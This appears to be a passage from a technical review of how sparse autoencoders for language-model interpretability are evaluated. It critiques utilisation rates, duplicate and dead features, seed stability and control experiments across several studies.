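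Distinct features can also fail the test at any of these cut-offs. Chaudhry and colleagues built artificial data from 1,024 ground-truth features that all shared a large common component:

$$d_j \propto \sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\,v$$

Here $u_j$ is specific to feature $j$ and $v$ is shared by all features. With $\rho=0.9$, any two features have a cosine of about 0.9, so an SAE that recovered every feature perfectly would appear to consist almost entirely of duplicates. Subtracting the average decoder direction before comparing features would solve this, because it removes $v$ and leaves the specific parts.

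In the same experiment, the TopK SAE with $k=16$ left 97.7% of its features dead. Both this figure and the cosines of the true directions could be mistaken for evidence that the data was redundant.

### Duplicates among the most active features

To find which features have duplicates, Zhang and Wang ranked each dictionary's features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on an input, and split them into quarters. They then counted links, which are pairs of active features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

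In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many links as the average active feature (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74). The most dominant quarter had more than its share of links in 71.5% of SAEs. Because 1.64 is a ratio, it would be the same whether 1% or 50% of the dictionary had duplicates.

Duplication among the 100 most dominant features is uneven across ReLU SAEs. On average, 20.5 of the 100 had a duplicate within the top quarter, and there were 296 links among the 100. An SAE with 20.5 such features could have at most about 200 links, so the average can reach 296 only if some SAEs have large clusters of duplicates while others have few. Counting links exaggerates the size of a cluster, because ten copies of one feature form 45 links but waste only nine places in the dictionary.

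Song and colleagues' experiment on artificial data suggests why duplicates would gather among the most active features. They divided 800 ground-truth features into ten equal clusters, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs with only 80 features. The SAEs gave common clusters more than a proportional share of the dictionary. By the researchers' fitted rule, a cluster that supplied 34% of the inputs took about 45% of the features. The dictionary was too narrow to give any cluster more features than the cluster itself contained, but the same tendency in a wider one would put spare features where activity is already greatest. Such a dictionary could have more features than it needs for common concepts and still miss rarer ones altogether.

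Duplicates among the most active features also inflate the effective number of features. If an SAE replaces each feature with two copies that each account for half of the original's activity, the effective number of features doubles.

Raising L0 may create more duplicates. In another experiment, Song and colleagues varied $k$ while the true number of active features stayed at eight. Recovery was best at $k=8$, dropped sharply below it and declined more slowly above it. They suggest that an SAE whose $k$ is too large can find all the true features but also learn near-duplicates, though they did not count the duplicates. Increasing $k$ usually revives dead features, so any resulting rise in utilisation should be checked for duplicates.

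### Sharding and absorption

In feature sharding, several features write nearly the same direction in different contexts. For example, an SAE might have one feature for colour in descriptions of women and another for colour at the start of a sentence, instead of a single feature for colour. Each input activates only one of these, so sharding does not worsen sparsity or reconstruction, and every shard counts towards the utilisation rate.

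The real example is a pair of features from a TopK SAE with 65,536 features, trained on Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", and the other fires on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The first fired 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Their encoder similarity is 0.21 and their decoder similarity is 0.74.

Zhang and Wang then tested whether the two features affect the model in the same way. They took 18 prompts in which neither feature was active at the chosen position and added each feature's decoder direction there, at the same strength. The first raised the model's score for the word "aim" by an average of 0.56 and the second by 0.61. The two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94. So features whose decoder directions share only about half of their squared length can have nearly the same effect later in the model. However, the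 test covered only one pair and one target word, and the pair would not have counted as duplicates at a cut-off of 0.8 for the cosine similarity between decoder directions.

Whether this pair should count as a duplicate depends on the question. The two features have similar decoder directions, so they are close to one feature in a count of distinct effects. But their encoders reliably separate articles from possessives, and an encoder's only input is the activation vector, so the layer's activations must distinguish the two contexts. Merging the pair would correct the count of directions but understate what the layer represents.

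Training methods that keep features alive could also cause sharding unintentionally. Zhang and Wang suggest, but did not test, that a penalty on dead features may favour sharding, because a shard stays active without adding anything new. The features that Wang and colleagues revived with AuxK would be worth checking for shards, since reviving them improved the reconstruction so little.

Feature absorption is a different failure, in which a general feature does not activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words beginning with "P" and another for "Paris". The first may not activate on "Paris" because the second already encodes the first letter. The two features represent different concepts, and the general one has a gap in its coverage, whereas in sharding no single feature covers the general concept.

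The decoder test can mistake a distinct feature for a duplicate. If the "Paris" feature's decoder direction is an equal mix of the "begins with P" direction and an orthogonal direction specific to Paris, its cosine with the "begins with P" feature is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, just above the cut-off. Removing the "Paris" feature as a duplicate would then delete the only feature for Paris.

Comparing when the features fire is of limited help. Of the pairs with similar decoder directions in Zhang and Wang's wider sample, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, as shards do. In another 15.3%, most of one feature's firings fell within the other's, which they consider compatible with absorption. However, complete absorption would also make the two fire separately, because the general feature does not fire where the specific one does. The remaining 63% or so fit neither pattern.

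### Spreading activation more evenly

Several papers treat high utilisation as a merit in itself. Chaudhry and colleagues designed their adaptive elastic net SAE to avoid dead features. In the earlier comparison on Pythia 70M, it had a lower Gini coefficient than the TopK SAE (0.67 against 0.90) but worse reconstruction. They interpret the concentration in the TopK SAE as a collapse onto "a highly redundant subset of features".

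A Gini coefficient measures how unevenly activation is spread across features, not whether the features are alike. An SAE with two perpendicular features that carry 80% and 20% of the activation has a Gini coefficient of 0.3 and an effective number of features of 1.65. If the first feature is split into four identical copies with 20% each, the Gini coefficient falls to zero and the effective number rises to 5, although the dictionary still contains only two distinct directions.

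The elastic net's loss may favour duplicate features because it includes a penalty on the square of each activation as well as an L1 penalty. If one feature has an activation of 10, the squared penalty is proportional to 100. If two identical features have activations of 5 each, they reconstruct the same vector, but the squared penalty is proportional to only 50. This penalty is a more likely cause of the more even feature use than the adaptive weights to which Chaudhry and colleagues attribute it, though they did not test it separately. They describe the weights as penalising highly active features more, but their formula gives a feature a smaller weight the more active it has been.

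Their results on the similarity of decoder directions, which they call coherence, are mixed:

| Model and L0 | SAE | Dead features | 90th percentile of coherence | Maximum coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, about 16 | TopK | 2.3% | 0.326 | 0.986 |
| | Adaptive elastic net | 6.6% | 0.685 | 0.936 |
| Pythia 70M, about 32 | TopK | 13.9% | 0.329 | 0.989 |
| | Adaptive elastic net | 1.3% | 0.628 | 0.963 |
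| Llama 3.1 8B, about 128 | TopK | 80.3% | 0.438 | 1.000 |
| | Adaptive elastic net | 39.3% | 0.218 | 0.989 |

On Pythia, the 90th percentile is about twice as high for the elastic net, so its features seem to be more alike overall. Chaudhry and colleagues mark the higher value as better on Pythia but the lower value as better on Llama. Much of their case that TopK is more redundant depends on the maximum, which a single pair of near-identical features can raise to 0.99.

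The Llama results are more favourable. The elastic net SAE had fewer dead features and a lower 90th percentile than TopK, but explained only 46.9% of the variance, against 65.6% for TopK. Neither SAE used AuxK or any other method of reviving features, so the comparison does not show how TopK performs as researchers usually train it.

These differences in coherence, like the gap in Gini coefficients, are between SAEs given the same activations, so they don't measure the layer's redundancy.

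### Comparing methods that saw different layers

Zeng and colleagues use utilisation to argue that their method, ScopeSAE, gives an SAE richer input. For each token, ScopeSAE picks the layer whose activation vector most influences the model's prediction, as estimated from gradients. It then trains one TopK SAE on the selected vectors. They compared ScopeSAE with five other methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Two of these also draw on several layers. RouteSAE learns which layer to use for each token, and a crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each layer.

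| Method | Layers available | Utilisation rate |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 3–11, one per token | 99.8% |
| RouteSAE | 3–11, one per token | 99.7% |
| TopK | 11 | 97.0% |
| ReLU | 11 | 29.0% |
| Crosscoder | 3–11 | 8.8% |

The utilisation rates do not support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that the activations ScopeSAE selects are rich enough to fill the dictionary with distinct directions, while a single layer's are not. TopK filled 97% of its dictionary from layer 11 alone. RouteSAE could draw on nine layers but took 99.4% of its vectors from one, and its rate is 0.1 percentage points below ScopeSAE's, or about 16 features out of 16,384. The crosscoder had access to all nine layers but used less of its dictionary than any other method.

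TopK and ReLU used activations from the same layer, so the large gap between them comes from the SAEs and their training. ScopeSAE and TopK used the same type of encoder but different activations, so the gap between them could come from the greater variety of activations across nine layers, the selection by influence on the prediction, or ordinary variation between training runs.

Zeng and colleagues check for duplicates using the mean absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions. ScopeSAE had the lowest mean, 0.0202, close to the 0.0176 expected for random directions in this model's 2,048 dimensions. But if the mean covers all pairs, duplicates would barely change it. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. If every feature had one exact copy, only 8,192 of those pairs would be duplicates, and the mean would rise by 0.00006.

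A far more redundant dictionary could have the same mean absolute cosine. For example, repeating each of about 370 random directions 44 times gives a dictionary of roughly the same size, with a mean absolute cosine that is also about 0.020. ScopeSAE's dictionary is surely nothing like this, but the average cannot rule it out. Measuring the similarity between each feature and its closest neighbour would rule it out, because that similarity would be 1 for every feature in the repeated dictionary.

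Comparing decoder directions could miss duplicates in a dictionary trained on several layers. For 87 of the 100 ScopeSAE features that Zeng and colleagues examined, all the selected vectors came from a single layer. The dictionary may therefore contain separate features for the same concept at different depths. If the model represents that concept in a different direction at each layer, the features' decoder directions will not match. Finding such duplicates would require comparing the texts on which the features fire. The comparison would have to allow for ScopeSAE reading only one layer per token, so the two features can rarely fire on the same token.

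## Testing whether the active features are useful

A dictionary without dead or duplicate features could still consist of meaningless features. Earlier results are mixed. Centring ESM3's activations revived features that captured more known biological concepts. But the features that AuxK revived in Llama's attention output barely improved the reconstruction, and the share of annotated features in Geneformer was only loosely related to utilisation across layers. Stronger evidence comes from data with known features, controls with no learned structure to find, repeated training runs, effects on the network's output and descriptions of individual features.

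### Data with known features

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, compared several SAE designs on SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with 16,384 ground-truth features in 768 dimensions. They gave each SAE exactly 16,384 features, so a perfect dictionary would have one for each ground-truth feature and none left over. The recovery score is the one that Song and colleagues used on their artificial data, the average similarity between learned directions $v_j$ and ground-truth directions $d_i$ paired one to one:

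$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1}{16{,}384}\sum_{\text{pairs }(i,j)} \lvert v_j\cdot d_i\rvert$$

When all directions are scaled to length one, a perfect dictionary scores 1. A dictionary that has learned nothing still scores above 0, because a random direction in 768 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.15 with the closest of 16,384 other random directions.

The table also gives the F1 score for detecting the rarest quarter of the ground-truth features. BeFOND is the team's own method. The modified designs included extra measures against dead features. Their figures come from one run each, while the others are averages of three runs.

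| SAE | Dead features | Utilisation rate | Recovery | F1, rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.3 | 100% | 0.898 | 0.952 |
| Matching Pursuit | 2 | 99.99% | 0.813 | 0.824 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 149 | 99.1% | 0.651 | 0.524 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 367 | 97.8% | 0.861 | 0.729 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 495 | 97.0% | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 504 | 96.9% | 0.812 | 0.585 |
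| BatchTopK | 1,672 | 89.8% | 0.536 | 0.298 |
| Matryoshka | 5,159 | 68.5% | 0.583 | 0.405 |
| JumpReLU | 8,092 | 50.6% | 0.483 | 0.187 |

Across all nine SAEs, higher utilisation goes with better recovery (rank correlation 0.80). Most of that correlation comes from the three SAEs with the lowest utilisation, which left between a tenth and a half of their features dead. Among the six with utilisation above 96%, the correlation is 0.37, and six results are too few to distinguish that from zero.

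Matching Pursuit is the clearest exception. It repeatedly selects the feature most similar to the part of the input not yet explained, then subtracts that feature's contribution. Only two of its features were dead on average, yet it recovered the true features less well than two modified designs with hundreds of dead features. It still did better than every unmodified design except BeFOND. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had earlier tested it with narrower dictionaries of 4,096 features. As they packed the same ground-truth features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They conclude that it exploits chance overlaps between directions.

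Low utilisation is more informative than high utilisation in this comparison because the dictionary has exactly as many features as there are true features. Each dead feature therefore leaves at least one true feature without a dictionary feature of its own. The JumpReLU SAE with 8,092 dead features could represent at most 8,292 of the 16,384 true features separately. A wider dictionary could have some dead features and still represent every true feature separately.

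Reviving dead features may well have helped the modified designs. JumpReLU's recovery was 0.483 with 8,092 dead features in the original version and 0.861 with 367 in the modified one. But the modified version also had a different learning-rate schedule and a lower L0, so the revived features may not account for all of the improvement.

Dictionaries with the same utilisation rate can differ widely in recovery. At a width of 4,096, three designs had no dead features in any of three runs. Their average recovery scores were 0.60 for ReLU, 0.71 for Matching Pursuit and 0.81 for BeFOND. A Matryoshka SAE with about 50 dead features scored 0.76, higher than ReLU and Matching Pursuit.

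An experiment with BeFOND itself gives an even starker contrast. The method has no encoder. It begins with a guess about which features are present and revises it over many steps. In its simplest form, the evidence for feature $i$ at each step is

$$a_i = v_i\cdot x - \tfrac12\lVert v_i\rVert^2 - \sum_{j\neq i}(v_i\cdot v_j)\,r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the current estimate of the probability that feature $j$ is present. The last term lets one explanation weaken another. Wet grass could mean rain or a sprinkler, but if the roof is wet too, rain is the likelier cause and the grass is no longer much evidence for the sprinkler.

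Vafaii and colleagues removed this interaction in a harder version of the benchmark, with only 256 dimensions. The SAE had a utilisation rate of 100%, but its recovery score was only 0.28. A random direction has a similarity of about 0.25 with the closest ground-truth feature, so the SAE's directions were hardly better than random. When they restored the part that lets features suppress one another, the score rose to 0.69, again with no dead features.

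A feature can also be active but badly learned because it is rare. With ordinary gradient descent, a feature's direction improves at a rate proportional to how often the feature fires. The most common feature on SynthSAEBench fires 800 times as often as the rarest, so the slowest part of the dictionary would take at least 800 times as long to learn as the fastest. With Adam, the minimum gap falls to the square root of 800, or about 28 times, according to a simplified analysis by Vafaii and colleagues. BeFOND divides out the effect of frequency when it updates the dictionary. This correction is exact only under idealised conditions, but BeFOND's F1 score on the rarest quarter of features suggests that it works well in practice.

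Utilisation counts as evidence in this setting only if it rises and falls with recovery over the range of interest. A researcher planning to compare rates of 95% and 99% on a real layer could first train the same design on SynthSAEBench at several settings and check whether such a difference predicts a difference in recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also define a uniqueness score, the number of different ground-truth features that the learned features match best, divided by the dictionary width. High utilisation with low uniqueness would mean that many learned features matched the same few ground-truth features. Even if utilisation tracks recovery on the benchmark, it may not do so in real networks, because every feature in the benchmark is a single direction and real features may not be.

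### Controls with nothing learned to find

Real layers have no list of true features, but a researcher can estimate what the utilisation rate would be if there were nothing to learn. Suppose the inputs are pure noise, spread equally in all directions, and a TopK SAE has 16,384 random features and $k=32$. By symmetry, each feature fires on about 0.2% of inputs, or roughly 20 times in a sample of 10,000. Almost all of them fire at least once, so the utilisation rate is close to 100%.

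For a more realistic control, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025). The resulting features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. A high share of active features with clear descriptions is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned the corresponding concepts.

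Even a random network receives real text, and it gives each word its own random vector. An SAE could therefore devote one feature to each common word, use its entire dictionary and earn high interpretability scores. Those features would describe real structure in the text, even though the network had not learned it. The usual scores may fail to detect a difference between trained and random networks, so the experiment does not show that SAEs find nothing more in trained ones.

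*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead. It fixed either the feature directions or the pattern of activations at random values and compared the results with fully trained SAEs. The restricted SAEs came close to the trained ones on interpretability, on detecting concepts with a few features and on editing the model's behaviour. One possible reply is that the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire when the decoder directions are fixed, and descriptions and concept detectors depend on that. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to attribute good scores to the learned directions, let alone to the number of features in use.

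One control that would make a utilisation rate easier to interpret is to train an identical SAE on artificial activation vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the layer's activations. These vectors have the same outlier severity and effective rank as the real ones but no sparse features. If the two SAEs have the same utilisation rate, the layer's mean and covariance are enough to explain it. A clearly lower rate on the real activations could mean that they lie along relatively few rays, like Dorrell's cross-shaped data.

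The other control is a copy of the network with random weights, given the same text. A difference between the two networks that remains after centring the activations and matching L0 would suggest that training had changed the representation. It wouldn't show that redundancy had changed, since training also alters the rank of the activations.

### Agreement between training runs

If a feature reflects something definite in the layer, another SAE trained on the same data should find it too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by changing only the random initialisation. It paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

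Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine training runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in no other run.

Firing frequency does not reliably predict which features will reappear in other runs. The features that fired most often in one SAE were shared with all eight others, and the rarest were shared with none. But a substantial number of unshared features fired more often than some features found in every run, so a strict frequency cut-off would discard some stable features and keep many unstable ones. Some unshared features had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

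In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) measured activity and seed stability in the same dictionaries. They called a feature live if it fired at least 100 times on 1.31 million tokens, and stable if two other SAEs each had a feature whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. Both columns in the table are shares of the whole dictionary.

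| Model | $k$ | Training tokens | Live | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 64 | 1 billion | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 1 billion | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 256 | 1 billion | 21.4% | 3.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 1 billion | 95.3% | 67.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 64 | 500 million | 91.9% | 56.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 500 million | 97.3% | 57.2% |

On Pythia-70M, utilisation and stability both fall as $k$ rises, with an extreme drop at the last step, $k=256$. Dead features explain only part of the drop in stability, because just 16% of the live features at that setting were stable. Raising $k$ usually revives features, so something may have gone wrong in training at this setting, where $k$ was half the number of dimensions in the layer. A very low utilisation rate would have been a useful warning. High utilisation rates are less helpful. The SAEs for Pythia-70M and GPT-2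 at $k=64$ had the same share of live features but differed by seven percentage points in stability, although unequal training may explain part of that gap.

Lim and colleagues also tried to use a single training run to predict which individual features were stable. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Pythia-70M at $k=64$, firing frequency scored 0.610. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was neighbour crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A combination of six statistics scored 0.869, and removing frequency from it made no difference. On GPT-2, frequency alone did no better than guessing.

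Crowded features were the more stable ones, which is surprising because a crowded region might seem to offer many interchangeable directions. To test whether crowded features just had more chances to match, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other dictionary, which preserved its internal geometry but destroyed any real correspondence. After the rotation, no feature had a match above 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which features came closest. Genuine matches also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost no correlation. Near-duplicates were rare in these dictionaries, so crowded features were mostly related to their neighbours rather than copies of them.

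The amount of training data can affect the match rate long after the SAE seems finished by other measures. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same strict definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. These are their results for Gemma 2 2B:

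| Training tokens | BatchTopK features shared with reference | ReLU features shared with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but most BatchTopK features still had no close match. The SAEs being compared probably started from the same random weights, so the comparison is not a pure test of seed stability. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with different starting weights. SAEs with different starts might agree even less.

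The features that matter most to the model can be much less reproducible than the rest. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they removed each one from the reconstruction. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, 5–11% of the top 50 features had a match in another run, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary.

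They trace this to massive activations, a few coordinates with enormous values on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the models they tested, 70–99.9% of the variance lies along one principal component, so an SAE has to reproduce that direction accurately, and it can do so in many ways. Call the direction $e$ and let $u$ be any unit vector perpendicular to it. The features $(e+u)/\sqrt2$ and $(e-u)/\sqrt2$, each with an activation of $c/\sqrt2$, add up to

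$$\frac{c}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{e+u}{\sqrt2} + \frac{c}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{e-u}{\sqrt2} = c\,e$$

The parts along $u$ cancel, so $u$ can differ between training runs. TopK training doesn't favour a single feature along $e$ over the pair as long as the SAE has active features to spare. An L1 penalty favours the single feature, because the penalty is $c$ for the single feature and $\sqrt2\,c$ for the pair.

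Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction hardly changed. Removing the dominant direction from the activations before training, and adding it back afterwards, raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. The share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. The unstable features that build the dominant direction are only about 1% of active features, so they barely affect a utilisation rate, but a researcher who inspects only the most important features may see mostly unstable ones.

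An unstable feature is not necessarily noise. As Delisle and Tan report, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by unstable features often reappear even when the individual features do not. The features from different runs may be different axes for the same small region. In that case, the region is a real property of the layer, but the number of features assigned to it may not be.

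Seed stability supports a claim based on utilisation if the active features reappear across runs far more often than those of a rotated dictionary. If a new training method raises utilisation from 50% to 95%, for example, the newly active features should match across runs about as often as the old ones. Reporting the share of the dictionary that is both active and stable would help show whether they do. Researchers should vary the order of the training data as well as the random initialisation. Paulo and Belrose used the same order in every run, as did Lim and colleagues, which probably makes agreement between runs easier.

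### Effect on the network's output

A layer can contain variation that later layers ignore. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct it anyway, and may use many features to do so. In 2024, Braun and colleagues proposed training SAEs on the network's output instead, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Their loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\Vert\,\hat p\big) + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

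where $p$ is the model's normal distribution of predictions for the next token and $\hat p$ is the distribution after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same. A feature that does not affect the predictions only adds to the penalty, so training tends to silence it.

These end-to-end SAEs needed fewer active features on each input, and fewer features in total, for the same model performance, so the smaller active set was better for explaining the model's behaviour. Suppose an ordinary SAE uses 15,000 of its 20,000 features, and 6,000 of those describe variation with no effect on the output. An end-to-end SAE of the same width, trained on the same layer, could drop those 6,000, lowering the utilisation rate from 75% to 45% without losing anything the model uses.

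Matching the output also has a weakness, because an SAE might lead the later layers to the right prediction through different computations from those in the original model. Braun and colleagues therefore also tested a version that had to reproduce the activations of later layers. Their experiments used small language models, so the size of the reduction in features may not carry over to larger ones.

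Removing features one at a time also measures their effect, but Delisle and Tan show that the results can mislead. In the example above, deleting $(e+u)/\sqrt2$ halves the contribution along $e$ and also leaves the other feature's $-u$ part uncancelled. In four models, removing only the part of each top-50 feature that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. A feature can therefore look essential because the SAE has made it cancel another one, whether or not the model uses it as a separate concept.

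A fairer test is to remove groups of features and find the smallest remaining set that keeps the model's loss within a fixed margin. Utilisation would be evidence of useful structure if nearly all the active features belonged to that set, or if SAEs with more active features preserved the model's behaviour better at the same L0. The evaluation should include inputs on which rare features fire.

### Rare features in a radiology model

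The SAE that Bouzid and colleagues trained on MAIRA-2, a model for chest X-ray reports, shows that how often a feature fires may reveal little about its meaning. For nearly every feature, they asked GPT-4o to write a description from 50 examples, half of which activated the feature. They then scored the description by how well GPT-4o could use it to predict whether the feature would fire on up to 200 new examples. Random guessing gives an F1 score of 0.5.

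Almost every feature fired often enough for this test, but only 288 of the 16,384 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. Bouzid and colleagues found no correlation between firing frequency and F1. The most active feature they discuss fired on 99.3% of the sampled tokens and scored 0.40. One of the clearest features, for an elevated hemidiaphragm (one side of the diaphragm sitting too high), scored 0.97 but fired on only 159 of 500,000 tokens (0.03%).

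Like the hypothetical cyclone feature, the hemidiaphragm feature would count as dead at a cut-off of one token in 1,000. Its exact score is somewhat uncertain, however, because the scoring used only half of the data and took positive examples from the strongest fifth of activations. If the 159 firings were split evenly between the halves, about 16 positive examples were available.

The low scores may also understate how many features are meaningful. GPT-4o was given only the text that accompanied the X-rays, so it could easily have missed a visual pattern. Bouzid and colleagues also accidentally reversed the order of the nested dictionaries in their Matryoshka SAE, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable.

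Frequency was more informative about how well a feature could steer the model's output. Bouzid and colleagues added a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations while it generated a report, then checked whether the report changed as expected. Among 50 features with F1 scores above 0.85, those that fired more often tended to produce more of the intended change (rank correlation 0.40). They suggest that the model learned these features better because they occurred more often in training. A rare feature could therefore be good for detecting a condition but poor for controlling what the model writes.

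Utilisation can show how many features are meaningful only if most active features pass a test like this one, including those near the frequency cut-off. A simple check is to group the features by frequency and report the share of each group with a description that predicts new examples well. Researchers should then look for repeats among the successful features. Bouzid and colleagues noticed seven cases of apparent repetition among the 61 MAIRA-2 features with scores above 0.85, including a second feature for an elevated hemidiaphragm.
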